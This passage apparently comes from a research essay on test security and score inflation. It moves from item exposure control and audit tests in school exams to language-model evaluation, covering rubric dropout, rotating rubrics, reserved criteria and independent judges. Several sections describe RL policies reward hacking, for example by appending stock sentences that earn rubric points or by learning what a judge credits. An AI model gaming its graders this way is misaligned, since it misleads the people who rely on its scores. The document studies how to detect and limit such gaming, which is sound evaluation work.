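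A ceiling limits the use of popular items but does little to bring neglected ones into use. With a ceiling of 0.35, 63% of the bank still went unused. Eggen therefore added a rule that makes item selection partly random during the first half of the test. The software then used 543 of the 680 items, and the average test had 28.2 items.

*a-Stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing* (Chang and Ying, 1999) proposes saving the most discriminating items for the end of the test. The testing company sorts the bank by discrimination and divides it into layers. The test starts with the least discriminating layer and works up. Within each layer, the software picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the person's estimated ability. Highly discriminating items are most useful when the software already has a good estimate of that ability, so using them early makes them less useful.

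The method works less well when the most discriminating items also tend to be the hardest, which is common, because the last layer then has few easy questions and the software overuses them. The remedy is to sort the items into small blocks of similar difficulty and assign one item from each block to every layer. In simulations reported in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, 2006), this reduced the unevenness of item use by about 74% and slightly improved accuracy. Layering can also lead the software to use too few of the highly discriminating items. *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019) recovered some precision by taking more questions from the layers that contain them.

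### How many questions two people share

Exposure rates determine how useful one person's memory is to the next. Suppose a bank has $N$ items, each test has $L$ questions, and item $i$ has exposure rate $r_i$. Two people both get item $i$ with probability $r_i^2$, so on average they share $\sum r_i^2$ questions. Dividing by $L$ gives the share of the test that overlaps. The exposure rates always add up to $L$, so their mean is $L/N$ and the average overlap becomes

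$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{L} = \frac{N}{L}\,\text{Var}(r) + \frac{L}{N}.$$

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) derive this formula in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* as an approximation for large numbers of tests. If each test draws 40 questions from a pool of 400 and every question is used equally often, the variance is zero and two people share 10% of their questions. If the software uses only 100 of the questions, each in 40% of tests, the variance is 0.03 and the overlap rises to 40%.

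The average overlap between two tests cannot exceed the highest exposure rate of any item, so capping each item's exposure also limits the overlap. In the researchers' main example, a simulated 20-question test with a bank of 360 items, the average overlap was about 30% without exposure control. Balancing the mathematical topics and applying a Sympson–Hetter exposure ceiling of 0.2 brought it below 10%.

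Enlarging the item bank helps little if the software keeps selecting the same items. In another simulation, doubling the bank from 360 to 720 items reduced the overlap only from 37% to 34%. The hundreds of questions that ETS planned to add would therefore have achieved little without limits on how often each was used.

Average overlap measures what one person can pass on to another, but Kaplan's employees pooled their memories. If 20 people each take a 40-question test drawn from an evenly used bank of 400, together they can expect to see $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ of the bank. With 4,000 items, they would see only 18%. Using items evenly therefore doesn't protect a small bank against an organised group.

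### Finding questions that have leaked

A high exposure rate doesn't prove that a question has leaked, and a rarely used question can leak the first time someone sees it. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, warns that researchers have often studied exposure when the real concern is compromise.

Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, look for compromise in the answers. If many people know a question in advance, it becomes easier. The testing company can therefore re-estimate an item's difficulty from recent answers and compare it with the original value. A common way to do this is to keep a running total,

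$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{b_0 - b_t}{\text{SE}_t} - k\right),$$

where $b_0$ is the original difficulty, $b_t$ is the estimate from batch $t$, $\text{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. With $k = 0.5$, an item that looks 1.5 standard errors easier in every batch reaches a total of 5 after five batches, though no single batch would be conclusive.

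*Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* describes a version that also checks whether the item has become less discriminating, since weak students who know the answer in advance will get it right as often as strong ones. Glas ran simulations in *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment* and found that such tests had moderate to good power to detect a change. The tests need a batch of answers before they can detect a leak, so some people will already have benefited from it.

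### Counting developers instead of test-takers

Exposure control relies on most future test-takers not having seen a given question. This assumption fails for language models because a developer who logs a question that an evaluator sends to one model can train every later model on it. An item that appears in 1% of a developer's test runs may be as exposed as one that appears in all of them. Exposure is therefore better measured by the share of developers who have received the item than by the share of test runs that include it.

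*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive testing to five public benchmarks. The system estimates a model's ability with up to 90% fewer questions, and needs only 41 of the roughly 5,600 in one benchmark. It chooses at random among the five most informative items, which is a simple form of exposure control. But the first item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the starting estimate, so every model gets the same one. This is harmless on a public benchmark, where the purpose is to save money, but on a private benchmark it would reveal that item to every developer on the first day.

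Random selection doesn't work well for a developer that tests many models either. If an evaluator gives 40 random items from a bank of 400 to each of a developer's 27 models, the number Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, the developer can expect to receive about 94% of the bank. Using the same 40 items every time would expose only 10%, but the developer would get 27 scores on one small set, so the evaluator would need to limit that feedback, perhaps with the Ladder.

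Leaks are also harder to detect in model evaluations than in student exams. A testing company can expect this month's students to be about as able as last month's, so it can suspect a leak when a question suddenly becomes easier. But new models are usually better than old ones, so questions become easier for them even without a leak. An evaluator would have to look for items that become easier faster than similar items do, using answers from a handful of developers' models instead of thousands of students.

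Unlike a test-taker, who sees the test items, a policy in training never sees the rubric's criteria and learns about each one only through the reward. The closest equivalent to an item's exposure rate is therefore the share of training updates in which a criterion counts toward the reward.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reduce this share by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge still checks every criterion, but the reward includes only some of the verdicts:

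$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is a criterion's weight and $c_j$ is the judge's verdict, as before. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The team dropped about 30% or 50% of the criteria in most runs and always kept at least three. The headache rubric has only three, so the method would leave it unchanged, but the medical rubrics in the study average about 30.

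GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so all of them need the same mask. The headache example shows why, if we ignore the three-criterion minimum. Answers A and B both list the warning signs and say when to see a doctor, and neither gives the dose limit. If A's mask left out the doctor criterion and B's left out the dose limit, A would score 1/3 and B would score 1, though they meet the same criteria. With one mask that leaves out the doctor criterion, all four answers score 1/3 and the stock sentence earns nothing at that step.

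The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

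The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model | Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
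| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout are 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard result is weak. Its 3-point gain comes from the 4B model with half the criteria dropped, and a second run of that configuration scored 23.1, no better than the model without dropout. The other HealthBench-Hard gains are smaller than the difference between those two runs. The ResearchQA results are more convincing because all six dropout configurations beat the ones without dropout, although each was run only once.

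Dropout mostly slows the decline and barely raises the best score a model reaches. On HealthBench-Hard, the 8B model peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would get a better medical model than one who trained with dropout for 600 steps. But finding the peak requires a better judge or some other warning sign, which dropout doesn't require. On ResearchQA, most of the decline remained even with dropout. The 8B model fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

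On the medical questions, the 8B model did no worse with 20% to 50% of the criteria dropped, but slightly worse with 60%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. The team also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, which lowered the late score on HealthBench-Hard to 27.0, the lowest of any 8B run, possibly because those were the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

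### What dropout does to a shortcut

Dropout doesn't keep any criterion secret, because a criterion left out of one update can count in the next, and similar criteria count in other questions' rubrics. With or without dropout, by the end of training the 8B model earned about 98% of the full medical rubric's points on the training questions, according to the training judge.

What changes is how steadily each criterion affects the reward. Let $\delta_j$ be how far an answer is above its group's average on criterion $j$. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is $\sum w_j \delta_j$. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the lead has

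$$\text{mean} = (1 - f)\sum_j w_j \delta_j, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1 - f)\sum_j w_j^2 \delta_j^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads by 8 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 8 points because of eight criteria worth one point each. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 4 points, but the standard deviation is 4 for the first and only 1.4 for the second. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore much noisier than the reward for an answer that is better in many ways, and this noise makes the trick slower to learn.

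Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. They also suggest that a shortcut is never reliably reinforced because the criterion it exploits keeps disappearing. This explanation is less persuasive for generic criteria such as "is well organised". Each question has its own mask, so with half the criteria dropped, a generic criterion still counts for about half the questions at every step. By step 600, when the benefits first appeared, the models had also gone through the training questions only about 1.3 times, so few questions had come up under several different masks.

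A shortcut can also survive if a rubric has several criteria for the same thing. One medical rubric has three criteria for the fact that a childhood elbow injury becomes rare after about age five. If a rubric has two versions of a criterion and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so both versions are dropped 50% of the time.

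Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both benchmarks. However, the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. In the other pair of runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse. Block dropout also groups criteria only within one rubric, so advice to see a doctor can still earn points on the next question.

### Rubrics that change during training

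Dropout varies which criteria count but not their content. Another approach is to change the criteria themselves as the policy learns to exploit them. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses rubrics that change during training. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of rubric methods, it adds rules that penalise new forms of reward hacking as they appear. For example, if a policy started ending every answer with advice to see a doctor, a new rule could deduct points when the advice didn't fit the case.

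Writing a rule against a shortcut targets the actual problem, which random dropout can't do, but the policy has to find the shortcut first. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this criticism and instead simulates reward hacking so that developers can repair the rubric before training.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang et al., 2026) trains a second model to write the rubrics. At every step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores each answer with each rubric. The policy's reward is its average score across the rubrics. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when its rubric distinguishes between the answers. Once every answer includes the stock sentence about a doctor, a criterion requiring that sentence no longer distinguishes between them, so the rubric writer can get a higher reward by writing a different criterion.

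Rewarding criteria only for separating answers could encourage arbitrary ones, such as a rule about the number of commas. The main version of EvoRubrics therefore also rewards similarity to a fixed reference rubric. Ding and colleagues report better results than with static rubrics. But they trained on HealthBench and used HealthBench-Hard as one of their main tests, so part of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's style of grading.

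Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric keeps each requirement and rewrites its wording when the judge applies it too loosely. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often misses. During training on HealthBench, MetaRubric changed 45.2% of the criteria at least once. The accuracy score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 8.8 to 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard with the changing rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained it again using only the final rubric, it reached 9.0, less than the 10.6 it got from ordinary training with the original rubric.

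They conclude that the order of the changes matters, because a rubric that corrects a policy's late mistakes may not help it at the start. Each result comes from one run, so the conclusion is tentative. If it is right, the benefit comes from matching the rubric to the policy's current weaknesses rather than from surprising the policy, since the underlying requirements don't change.

### Fresh items and single-use sets

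An evaluator can also write new items for each test. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks such as customer support. One AI agent writes tests from a specification, and another revises the instructions of the agent being tested until that agent passes the visible tests. Between 30% and 60% of the tests stay hidden, and every trial has a new set.

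In successful trials, agents built from the original specifications passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After Rehan changed the specifications and had the agents updated, the figure was 78%. The hidden tests therefore revealed many faults that the visible ones had missed. Rehan proposes that in real use, a hidden test that an agent fails should become visible so that developers can fix the problem. That test can no longer serve as a hidden test, so someone has to write a replacement.

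New items protect against memorised answers, but they may still follow a familiar pattern, as new questions did in Texas and on Chatbot Arena.

An evaluator can go further by using a private set once, reporting the score and retiring the set. Even if the developer logged the questions or learned something from the score, the next test is unaffected unless its set resembles the old one. The main drawback is lower precision. With a bank of 4,000 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Dividing the bank into ten single-use sets of 400 raises that to 2.5 points, and the difference between two models tested on different sets has a standard error of about 3.5 points. This figure excludes any difference in difficulty between the sets, which the evaluator would have to estimate by testing models that developers can't use to record the items.

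Single-use sets and dropout address different kinds of leakage. A single-use set stops a developer from learning about particular items through testing, but doesn't prevent a policy from learning to satisfy typical criteria during training. Dropout weakens that learning, though it doesn't protect the final test. A developer could use both, with dropout during training and a new set of items for the final test.

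### Whether rotation makes the grader a better target

If criteria keep changing, the judge may be the most stable thing left for a policy to learn. A policy that can't rely on one stock sentence might instead learn what the judge credits in general, such as confident claims that the answer is complete. Some models already reason about their graders, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to study whether varied training makes such habits spread.

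The dropout results give only indirect evidence. If dropout pushed the policy towards exploiting the judge, the gap between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's scores should grow. With half the criteria dropped, the gap for the 8B model shrank from 40.3 to 38.4 points on HealthBench-Hard and from 37.2 to 29.5 on ResearchQA. For the 1.7B model, it grew slightly on HealthBench-Hard, from 50.0 to 52.5. So dropout doesn't seem to make this kind of exploitation much worse, and may reduce it.

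But the gap measures how much undeserved credit the policy gets, not whether the policy reasons about the judge. Dropout also adds little variety, because the questions, the judge and the full set of criteria stay the same.

Rubrics that a second model keeps rewriting would be a better test, since their content changes much more. Ding and colleagues' results can't answer the question, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation. If the policy had learned what that judge tends to reward, its test scores would have gone up too.

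Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model for the same number of steps, some with a fixed rubric, some with dropout and some with rewritten rubrics. They could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to change what each copy believes about its grader and see which copy's behaviour changes most. Adding a group trained with several judges in rotation would show whether varying the judge reduces the effect or whether the policy learns what all the judges have in common.

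## How audit tests reveal inflated scores

Changing items and criteria can slow leakage, but it doesn't show how much a score has already been inflated. An evaluator needs an audit measure to estimate the inflation. This is a second test, set of items or judge that nobody has prepared for. If the main score rises much more than the audit score, part of the rise may not reflect real improvement.

### Subtracting one gain from the other

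Suppose scores on a school test rise by 0.5 standard deviations over four years, while scores on an audit test of the same subject rise by 0.2. The estimated inflation is the difference between the gains:

$$D = G_{\text{main}} - G_{\text{audit}} = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3.$$

Both gains are estimates, so the difference has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{main}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{audit}}^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_{\text{main}}\,\text{SE}_{\text{audit}}},$$

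where $r$ is the correlation between the errors in the two gains.

If 1,000 students take each test in each year, each gain has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$. When different students take the two tests, $r$ is zero and the standard error of the difference is about 0.063, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.42. When the same students take both tests and their scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.028 and the interval narrows to between 0.24 and 0.36. Real intervals are usually wider, because students in the same school tend to have similar scores.

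The interval accounts only for chance variation in which students took the tests. The 0.3 is good evidence of inflation only if the tests are also comparable in content, difficulty and student effort.

- **Content:** Real learning may not carry over fully to the audit test. If only 80% of it does, an audit gain of 0.2 implies a real gain of 0.25, and inflation is 0.25 rather than 0.3.
- **Difficulty:** If the audit test is so easy that most students already get nearly everything right, its scores have little room to rise.
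- **Motivation:** Low effort cancels out if it lowers the audit score equally in both years. If students try less hard in the second year and lose 0.1 as a result, the audit gain should have been 0.3, and inflation is only 0.2.

Koretz and Béguin list further problems with using a separate test. NAEP, the national assessment that researchers compared with state tests in Kentucky and Texas, covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Schools may also exclude different students from the two tests, and the tests usually have different scales.

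People also disagree about how large an audit gain must be to confirm a gain on the main test. After Congress passed No Child Left Behind, a law that held schools accountable for state test scores, NAEP's governing board asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel concluded that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should confirm growth on a state test, since the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, the audit gain of 0.2 would confirm the main gain of 0.5.

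Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the state test with its purpose. People who read a mathematics score usually want to know whether students can do mathematics, whatever the question format. If a gain disappears when the format changes, the score was misleading. The panel's rule can help show whether students learned anything, but not whether they learned as much as the state reported.

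### What the audit has to change

Lax security, to which *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes inflation, and narrow teaching can both raise the main score without raising the audit score. A gap between the two scores therefore isn't enough to identify the cause, and separating the two explanations requires an audit that changes only one thing.

*Myths of official measurement* describes an audit that retested the same students on the same questions. Achievement was twice as high in the official data as in the independent tests. Unfamiliar questions can't explain this gap, so the likely cause is how schools gave or marked the official tests. Within schools, the gap was smaller in grades with several test booklets and external marking. This supports the argument about test security, at least in the places with weak governance that the paper focuses on.

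Other causes of inflation require other changes. The table shows what each kind of audit can detect, along with a similar check for language models.

| What the audit changes | What a gap suggests | Similar check for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives and marks the test | Cheating or lenient marking | Have a more accurate judge re-grade the same answers |
| The particular questions | Memorised answers | Write new questions that match a public benchmark |
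| The style of the questions | Coaching | Ask about cases where a stock answer would be wrong |
| The topics | Reallocation | Score criteria of a type that training never rewarded |

An audit misses inflation if it shares the feature of the official test that people have learned to exploit. The parallel form that Koretz, Linn and colleagues used to check students' effort had the same design as the official test, so on its own it would have shown no inflation, and the gap in mathematics appeared only on the old test.

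### Audit items inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring assessment, which puts audit items into the main test. The same students answer both kinds of item on the same day. They have little reason to try less hard on the audit items, since the whole test counts.

Content audit items cover important material that the test normally leaves out. Style audit items present familiar material in a new way. For example, a test may always show graphs of straight lines that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero. Students can learn to read such graphs without understanding what the slope means, so a style audit item might show a line that slopes downwards.

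The test developer has to decide which kinds of novelty matter:

1. Specify the conclusion that people will draw from the score. A downward slope is a fair test of understanding linear equations, but a question about calculus would be new without being relevant.
2. Compare several years of tests and their scoring rubrics, looking for content and styles that keep recurring.
3. Read test-preparation books to find out which patterns teachers probably know about. One book for the Massachusetts test told students that it often tested the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third.
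4. Look for important material that the tests repeatedly omit. This is harder than spotting repetition, because the developer has to keep the whole subject in mind.

Koretz and Béguin suggest pairing each audit item with ordinary items that share a recurring feature the audit item avoids. For the triangle rule, the audit item could test a related fact about triangles that the exam had never used. A student who understands the topic should do about as well on both kinds of item, allowing for any difference in difficulty.

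Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make every item unpredictable because this would require writing far more questions and would make scores from different years hard to compare.

### Five designs for self-monitoring tests

Testing companies usually compare years by repeating some questions, called linking items. If students do better on these than last year's students did, the company infers that students have improved. If students do equally well on the linking items but better on the rest of the test, the company infers that the rest has become easier.

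This method fails when teachers coach students on the linking items or similar ones. The company then mistakes score gains from coaching for learning and builds the inflation into the scale. A new audit item will also seem harder than it is, because the company judges its difficulty against linking items that coaching has made easier.

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which deal with this problem in different ways.

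| Design | When students see audit items | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The same set every year from the first | All items share a scale set before any coaching | Nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the audit items |
| Rotating sets | Several sets in the first year, then one at a time | The audit items are harder to prepare for | The developer still has to predict which patterns to avoid |
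| Added later | After two or more years | The items can target coaching that is known to occur | Inflation before that point can't be measured directly |
| Early and late sets | One set from the first year and another added later | The early set can connect the late one to the original scale | The early set must be free of inflation, and both take up space |
| Calibrated elsewhere | Added later, with students outside the system also taking them | Students who weren't coached can connect the items to the original scale | It is expensive, and the other students may try less hard or have learned different material |

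Koretz and Béguin expect adding audit items later to be among the most common designs. This design can still show differences in score inflation between schools. Suppose students in schools with fast-rising scores answer 80% of ordinary items and 60% of audit items correctly, while students in other schools answer 70% and 62% correctly. The gaps are 20 and 8 points. If the audit items are harder, that should affect both groups, so the 12-point difference between the gaps suggests more inflation in the schools with fast-rising scores. This comparison doesn't measure total inflation, because the effect of coaching that was equally common in both groups would cancel out.

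Koretz and Barron had already tried a simpler version of this in Kentucky, where the state test reused some items. They checked whether schools with larger score gains found new items harder, relative to reused ones, than other schools did. They found a modest relationship in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading.

The reading result doesn't show that Kentucky's scores were free of inflation, since fourth-grade reading gains on the state test had far exceeded those on NAEP. The new and reused items probably had a lot in common, so preparing for the reused items would also have helped students with the new ones. Koretz and Béguin make the same point about the study in general, and think it probably detected less inflation than well-designed audit items could have.

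Koretz, Jennings and colleagues later ran three pilot studies of self-monitoring assessments. By the time they analysed New York's mathematics tests, teachers had had several years to learn the tests' recurring patterns. Audit items added at that stage can be well targeted, but they tend to understate inflation because some coaching may also raise scores on the audit items, and comparisons between schools miss any inflation the schools share.

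Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick commented on the proposal in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2010), which appeared in the journal that published it. Koretz and Béguin acknowledge practical and political obstacles to self-monitoring assessments. Test developers would have to say much more precisely what each item is meant to represent. Everyone in the system also wants scores to rise, while an audit can only leave the reported gain unchanged or reduce it. They therefore think that these assessments need either a policy change or an independent organisation with no stake in the scores.

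### When people prepare for the audit

An audit item stops working once people can predict it. If the main score rises by 0.5 and the real improvement is 0.2, an uncontaminated audit shows a gap of 0.3. If preparing for the audit items inflates the audit score by 0.2, the gap falls to 0.1. The main score is still inflated by 0.3, but someone looking only at the gap would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

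Koretz and Béguin suggest ways to delay this. If audit items differ from one another and appear rarely, teachers gain little by preparing for any one kind. Developers can also give the first audit items to only a sample of students, so the items are still new to most students the following year.

Sampling offers less protection with language models, because a developer can log every item it receives. A set of audit items is therefore reliably new to that developer only the first time it is used.

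### Private copies of public benchmarks

Evaluators can audit a public benchmark by writing a private one that resembles it as closely as possible. An early example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI created to check scores on GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems and matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

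Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and in several model families the drop appeared at almost every size. But many of the best models of the time showed little or no drop. The new problems were therefore probably not much harder, because harder problems should have lowered those models' scores too, unless the models were already close to full marks. On the new ImageNet images, by contrast, every model scored lower.

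Small gaps on GSM1k mean little. For a model that solves about 80% of each set, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1205} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1319}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

using 1,205 new problems and the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. A gap of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. When researchers test dozens of models, the largest gap also tends to be exaggerated, for the same reason that the best of 27 scores is.

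Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence of memorisation. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K problems and compared it with the model's gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the public problems tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of about 0.6. So exposure to the public problems probably explains some of the gaps, though far from all of the variation between models.

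A model can memorise a benchmark and still show only a small gap between its scores on the public test and a private copy, because an audit measures how much memorisation affects the score. Baidu's ERNIE recited most of GSM8K but did nearly as well on the problems it didn't recite, so a private copy might have shown a gap of only a few points. Checking for recitation can reveal that a test leaked, while testing on new problems shows whether the leak affected the score.

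GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, since the best models solve such problems easily. MaxxBench applies a similar idea to programming, but the drops of 13 to 16 points on its altered tasks could just mean that those tasks are harder. The evaluator could check this by testing a model of similar ability whose developer never had access to the original tasks. The drops would be fairly strong evidence of preparation for the original tasks if that model lost only 2 points, but no evidence if it also lost 13.

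Such a model may be hard to find for a well-known benchmark. An easier approach is to write all the items together, divide them at random and publish only one half. Before publication, the evaluator can check that the halves are equally hard by running existing models on both, as long as those models' developers can't log the questions. As with randomly divided programming tests, the evaluator can use the private half to detect memorisation of the published items, but not skill at a familiar kind of item.

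### Judges that played no part in training

A judge can serve as an audit measure if its scores have never influenced training. The evaluator should compare gains instead of final scores, because some judges are stricter than others.

Suppose the untrained model's answers average 0.40 under the training judge and 0.30 under the audit judge. After training, the averages are 0.70 and 0.45. The gap between the judges is now 0.25, but 0.10 of that was there before training. The average rose by 0.30 under the training judge and by 0.15 under the audit judge, so only half of the improvement measured by the training judge also appears in the audit.

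Gains can still differ because of scale, since one judge may give high scores more readily than the other. To check, the evaluator can have experts improve a set of answers and see how much each judge's score rises. If the training judge's score rises twice as much as the audit judge's on these improvements, the same ratio after training isn't evidence of inflation.

An audit's result also depends on whether the judge uses the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained medical policy when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when judging without it.

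A judge is no longer independent if developers use its scores to choose a checkpoint or training method. The chosen model will then partly reflect what that judge scores highly, even though the judge's scores were never used as a reward. A final audit therefore needs a different judge or human graders.

### Reserving part of a hidden rubric

The procedure below combines these designs into a possible way to audit a model trained on a hidden rubric. None of the studies tested it as a whole.

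1. **Reserve criteria by type.** Before training, sort all the criteria into types, such as medical facts, safety advice, clear communication and fitting the advice to the user. Put criteria that ask for nearly the same thing in one group and keep the group together. Reserve some groups from every type, and also reserve one or two whole types.
2. **Measure the starting point.** Score the untrained model on the used and reserved criteria, with a judge that won't take part in training.
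3. **Fix the dates and limit the looks.** Decide in advance to score the reserved criteria at, say, three points after that. Tell the training team only whether the model passed.
4. **Compare the gains.** Subtract the gain on the reserved criteria from the gain on the used ones, separately for familiar types and for wholly reserved types.
5. **Retire criteria that influence a decision.** If a result leads the team to stop training, change the reward or choose one version over another, treat those reserved criteria as used and write new ones.

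Suppose an evaluator does this with 500 medical questions and gets these results at the last look:

| Criteria | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the reward | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Reserved, from the same types | 0.40 | 0.62 | +0.22 |
| Reserved, from types never rewarded | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The gap between scores on the used criteria and on reserved criteria of the same types is 0.08. To find its standard error, the evaluator calculates the gap for each question and divides the standard deviation of those 500 gaps by $\sqrt{500}$. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.018. Each of the three looks adds a chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator should require stronger evidence at each one. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by three gives a margin of about 2.4 standard errors, or 0.043. The gap is therefore probably between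 0.04 and 0.12.

About three quarters of the gain carried over to criteria the reward never used, which suggests that the model learned more than the specific criteria it was trained on. But scores fell on the types of criteria that training never rewarded. An evaluator who had reserved only a random selection of criteria would have seen a fairly good result and missed the loss of clear communication, or whatever the omitted types measured.

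The used and reserved criteria may differ in how easy they are to improve on. A developer who can train two copies of the model can remove this problem by swapping the two sets between them, as LeakScale did with leaked answers. Swapping works for criteria from familiar types but less well for whole types, because copies trained on different types may learn quite different things.

Limiting the number of looks also limits what the training team can learn. Three pass-or-fail results have only eight possible combinations, whereas three full lists of verdicts would reveal which criteria the model had failed. Step 5 takes the most work because each decision uses up criteria that experts have to replace. The evaluator could reduce this work by scoring only part of the reserved set at each look and saving the rest.

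Reserved criteria can still miss a lot of inflation. A stock sentence may satisfy both the used and the reserved criteria, so both scores rise and no gap appears. A model that guesses what graders usually want can produce the same result. The gap also doesn't capture anything the model learned from similar rubrics before this training began, just as audit items added to school tests don't capture inflation from before they were added.

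Audit tests also cannot detect a fault that no criterion covers, such as a dangerous claim that nobody thought to prohibit. To find such faults, the evaluator needs to have physicians read a sample of the answers without the rubric, and to include cases like the paracetamol overdose, where the usual advice would do harm.

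## What secrecy costs, and what can safely be made public

Audit tests, reserved criteria and single-use items all require an evaluator to keep something secret, which has disadvantages for both the people being graded and the evaluator.

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea that secrecy makes people study everything at least as far back as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of their subject an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it.

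### Announcing what a test will cover

Hiding a test's content can also lead people to learn nothing. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing to catching speeding drivers. If the police can watch only part of a road, announcing where they are stops speeding only there. Keeping their location secret might stop speeding on the whole road, or might not stop it at all if drivers think they are unlikely to be caught.

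Suppose a course has ten topics, a test covers four of them, and a student gains 10 units of benefit for each tested topic they know. If the teacher announces the four topics, learning one of them is worth 10 and learning any other is worth nothing. If the teacher keeps them secret, every topic has a 40% chance of being tested, so learning it is worth 4 on average.

| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the teacher announces the four | Topics learned if the teacher doesn't |
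|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |

Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to people who find learning difficult, and a vaguer standard to more able people. By the same reasoning, a large AI company has the resources to prepare for everything a hidden test might include, while a small university team might make more progress if it knew what to work on.

The example assumes that preparing for a topic means learning it. But if a stock sentence earns the points, announcing the topic might not lead to even that much learning.

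### Hiding the weights

Ederer and colleagues study an evaluator who announces the measures but sets their weights by coin toss. Suppose an evaluator pays a developer to improve a medical model's accuracy and clarity. One of these costs 1.5 times as much to improve as the other, and only the developer knows which.

Let $e$ and $d$ be the improvements, in points, on two measures, where the first is cheaper to improve. The developer's cost is $\frac{1}{2}(e + 1.5d)^2$. If the evaluator pays 4 units for each point on either measure, the developer works only on the cheaper one and improves it by 4 points.

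Now suppose the evaluator will toss a coin after the work is done, then pay 10 units per point on one measure and nothing on the other. A developer that worked only on the cheaper measure would have a 50% chance of getting nothing, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both. In the model, its choices satisfy

$$e + \lambda d = \frac{\beta(1+k)}{\lambda + 1}, \qquad e^{\,r\beta(1-k)(e-d)} = \frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda},$$

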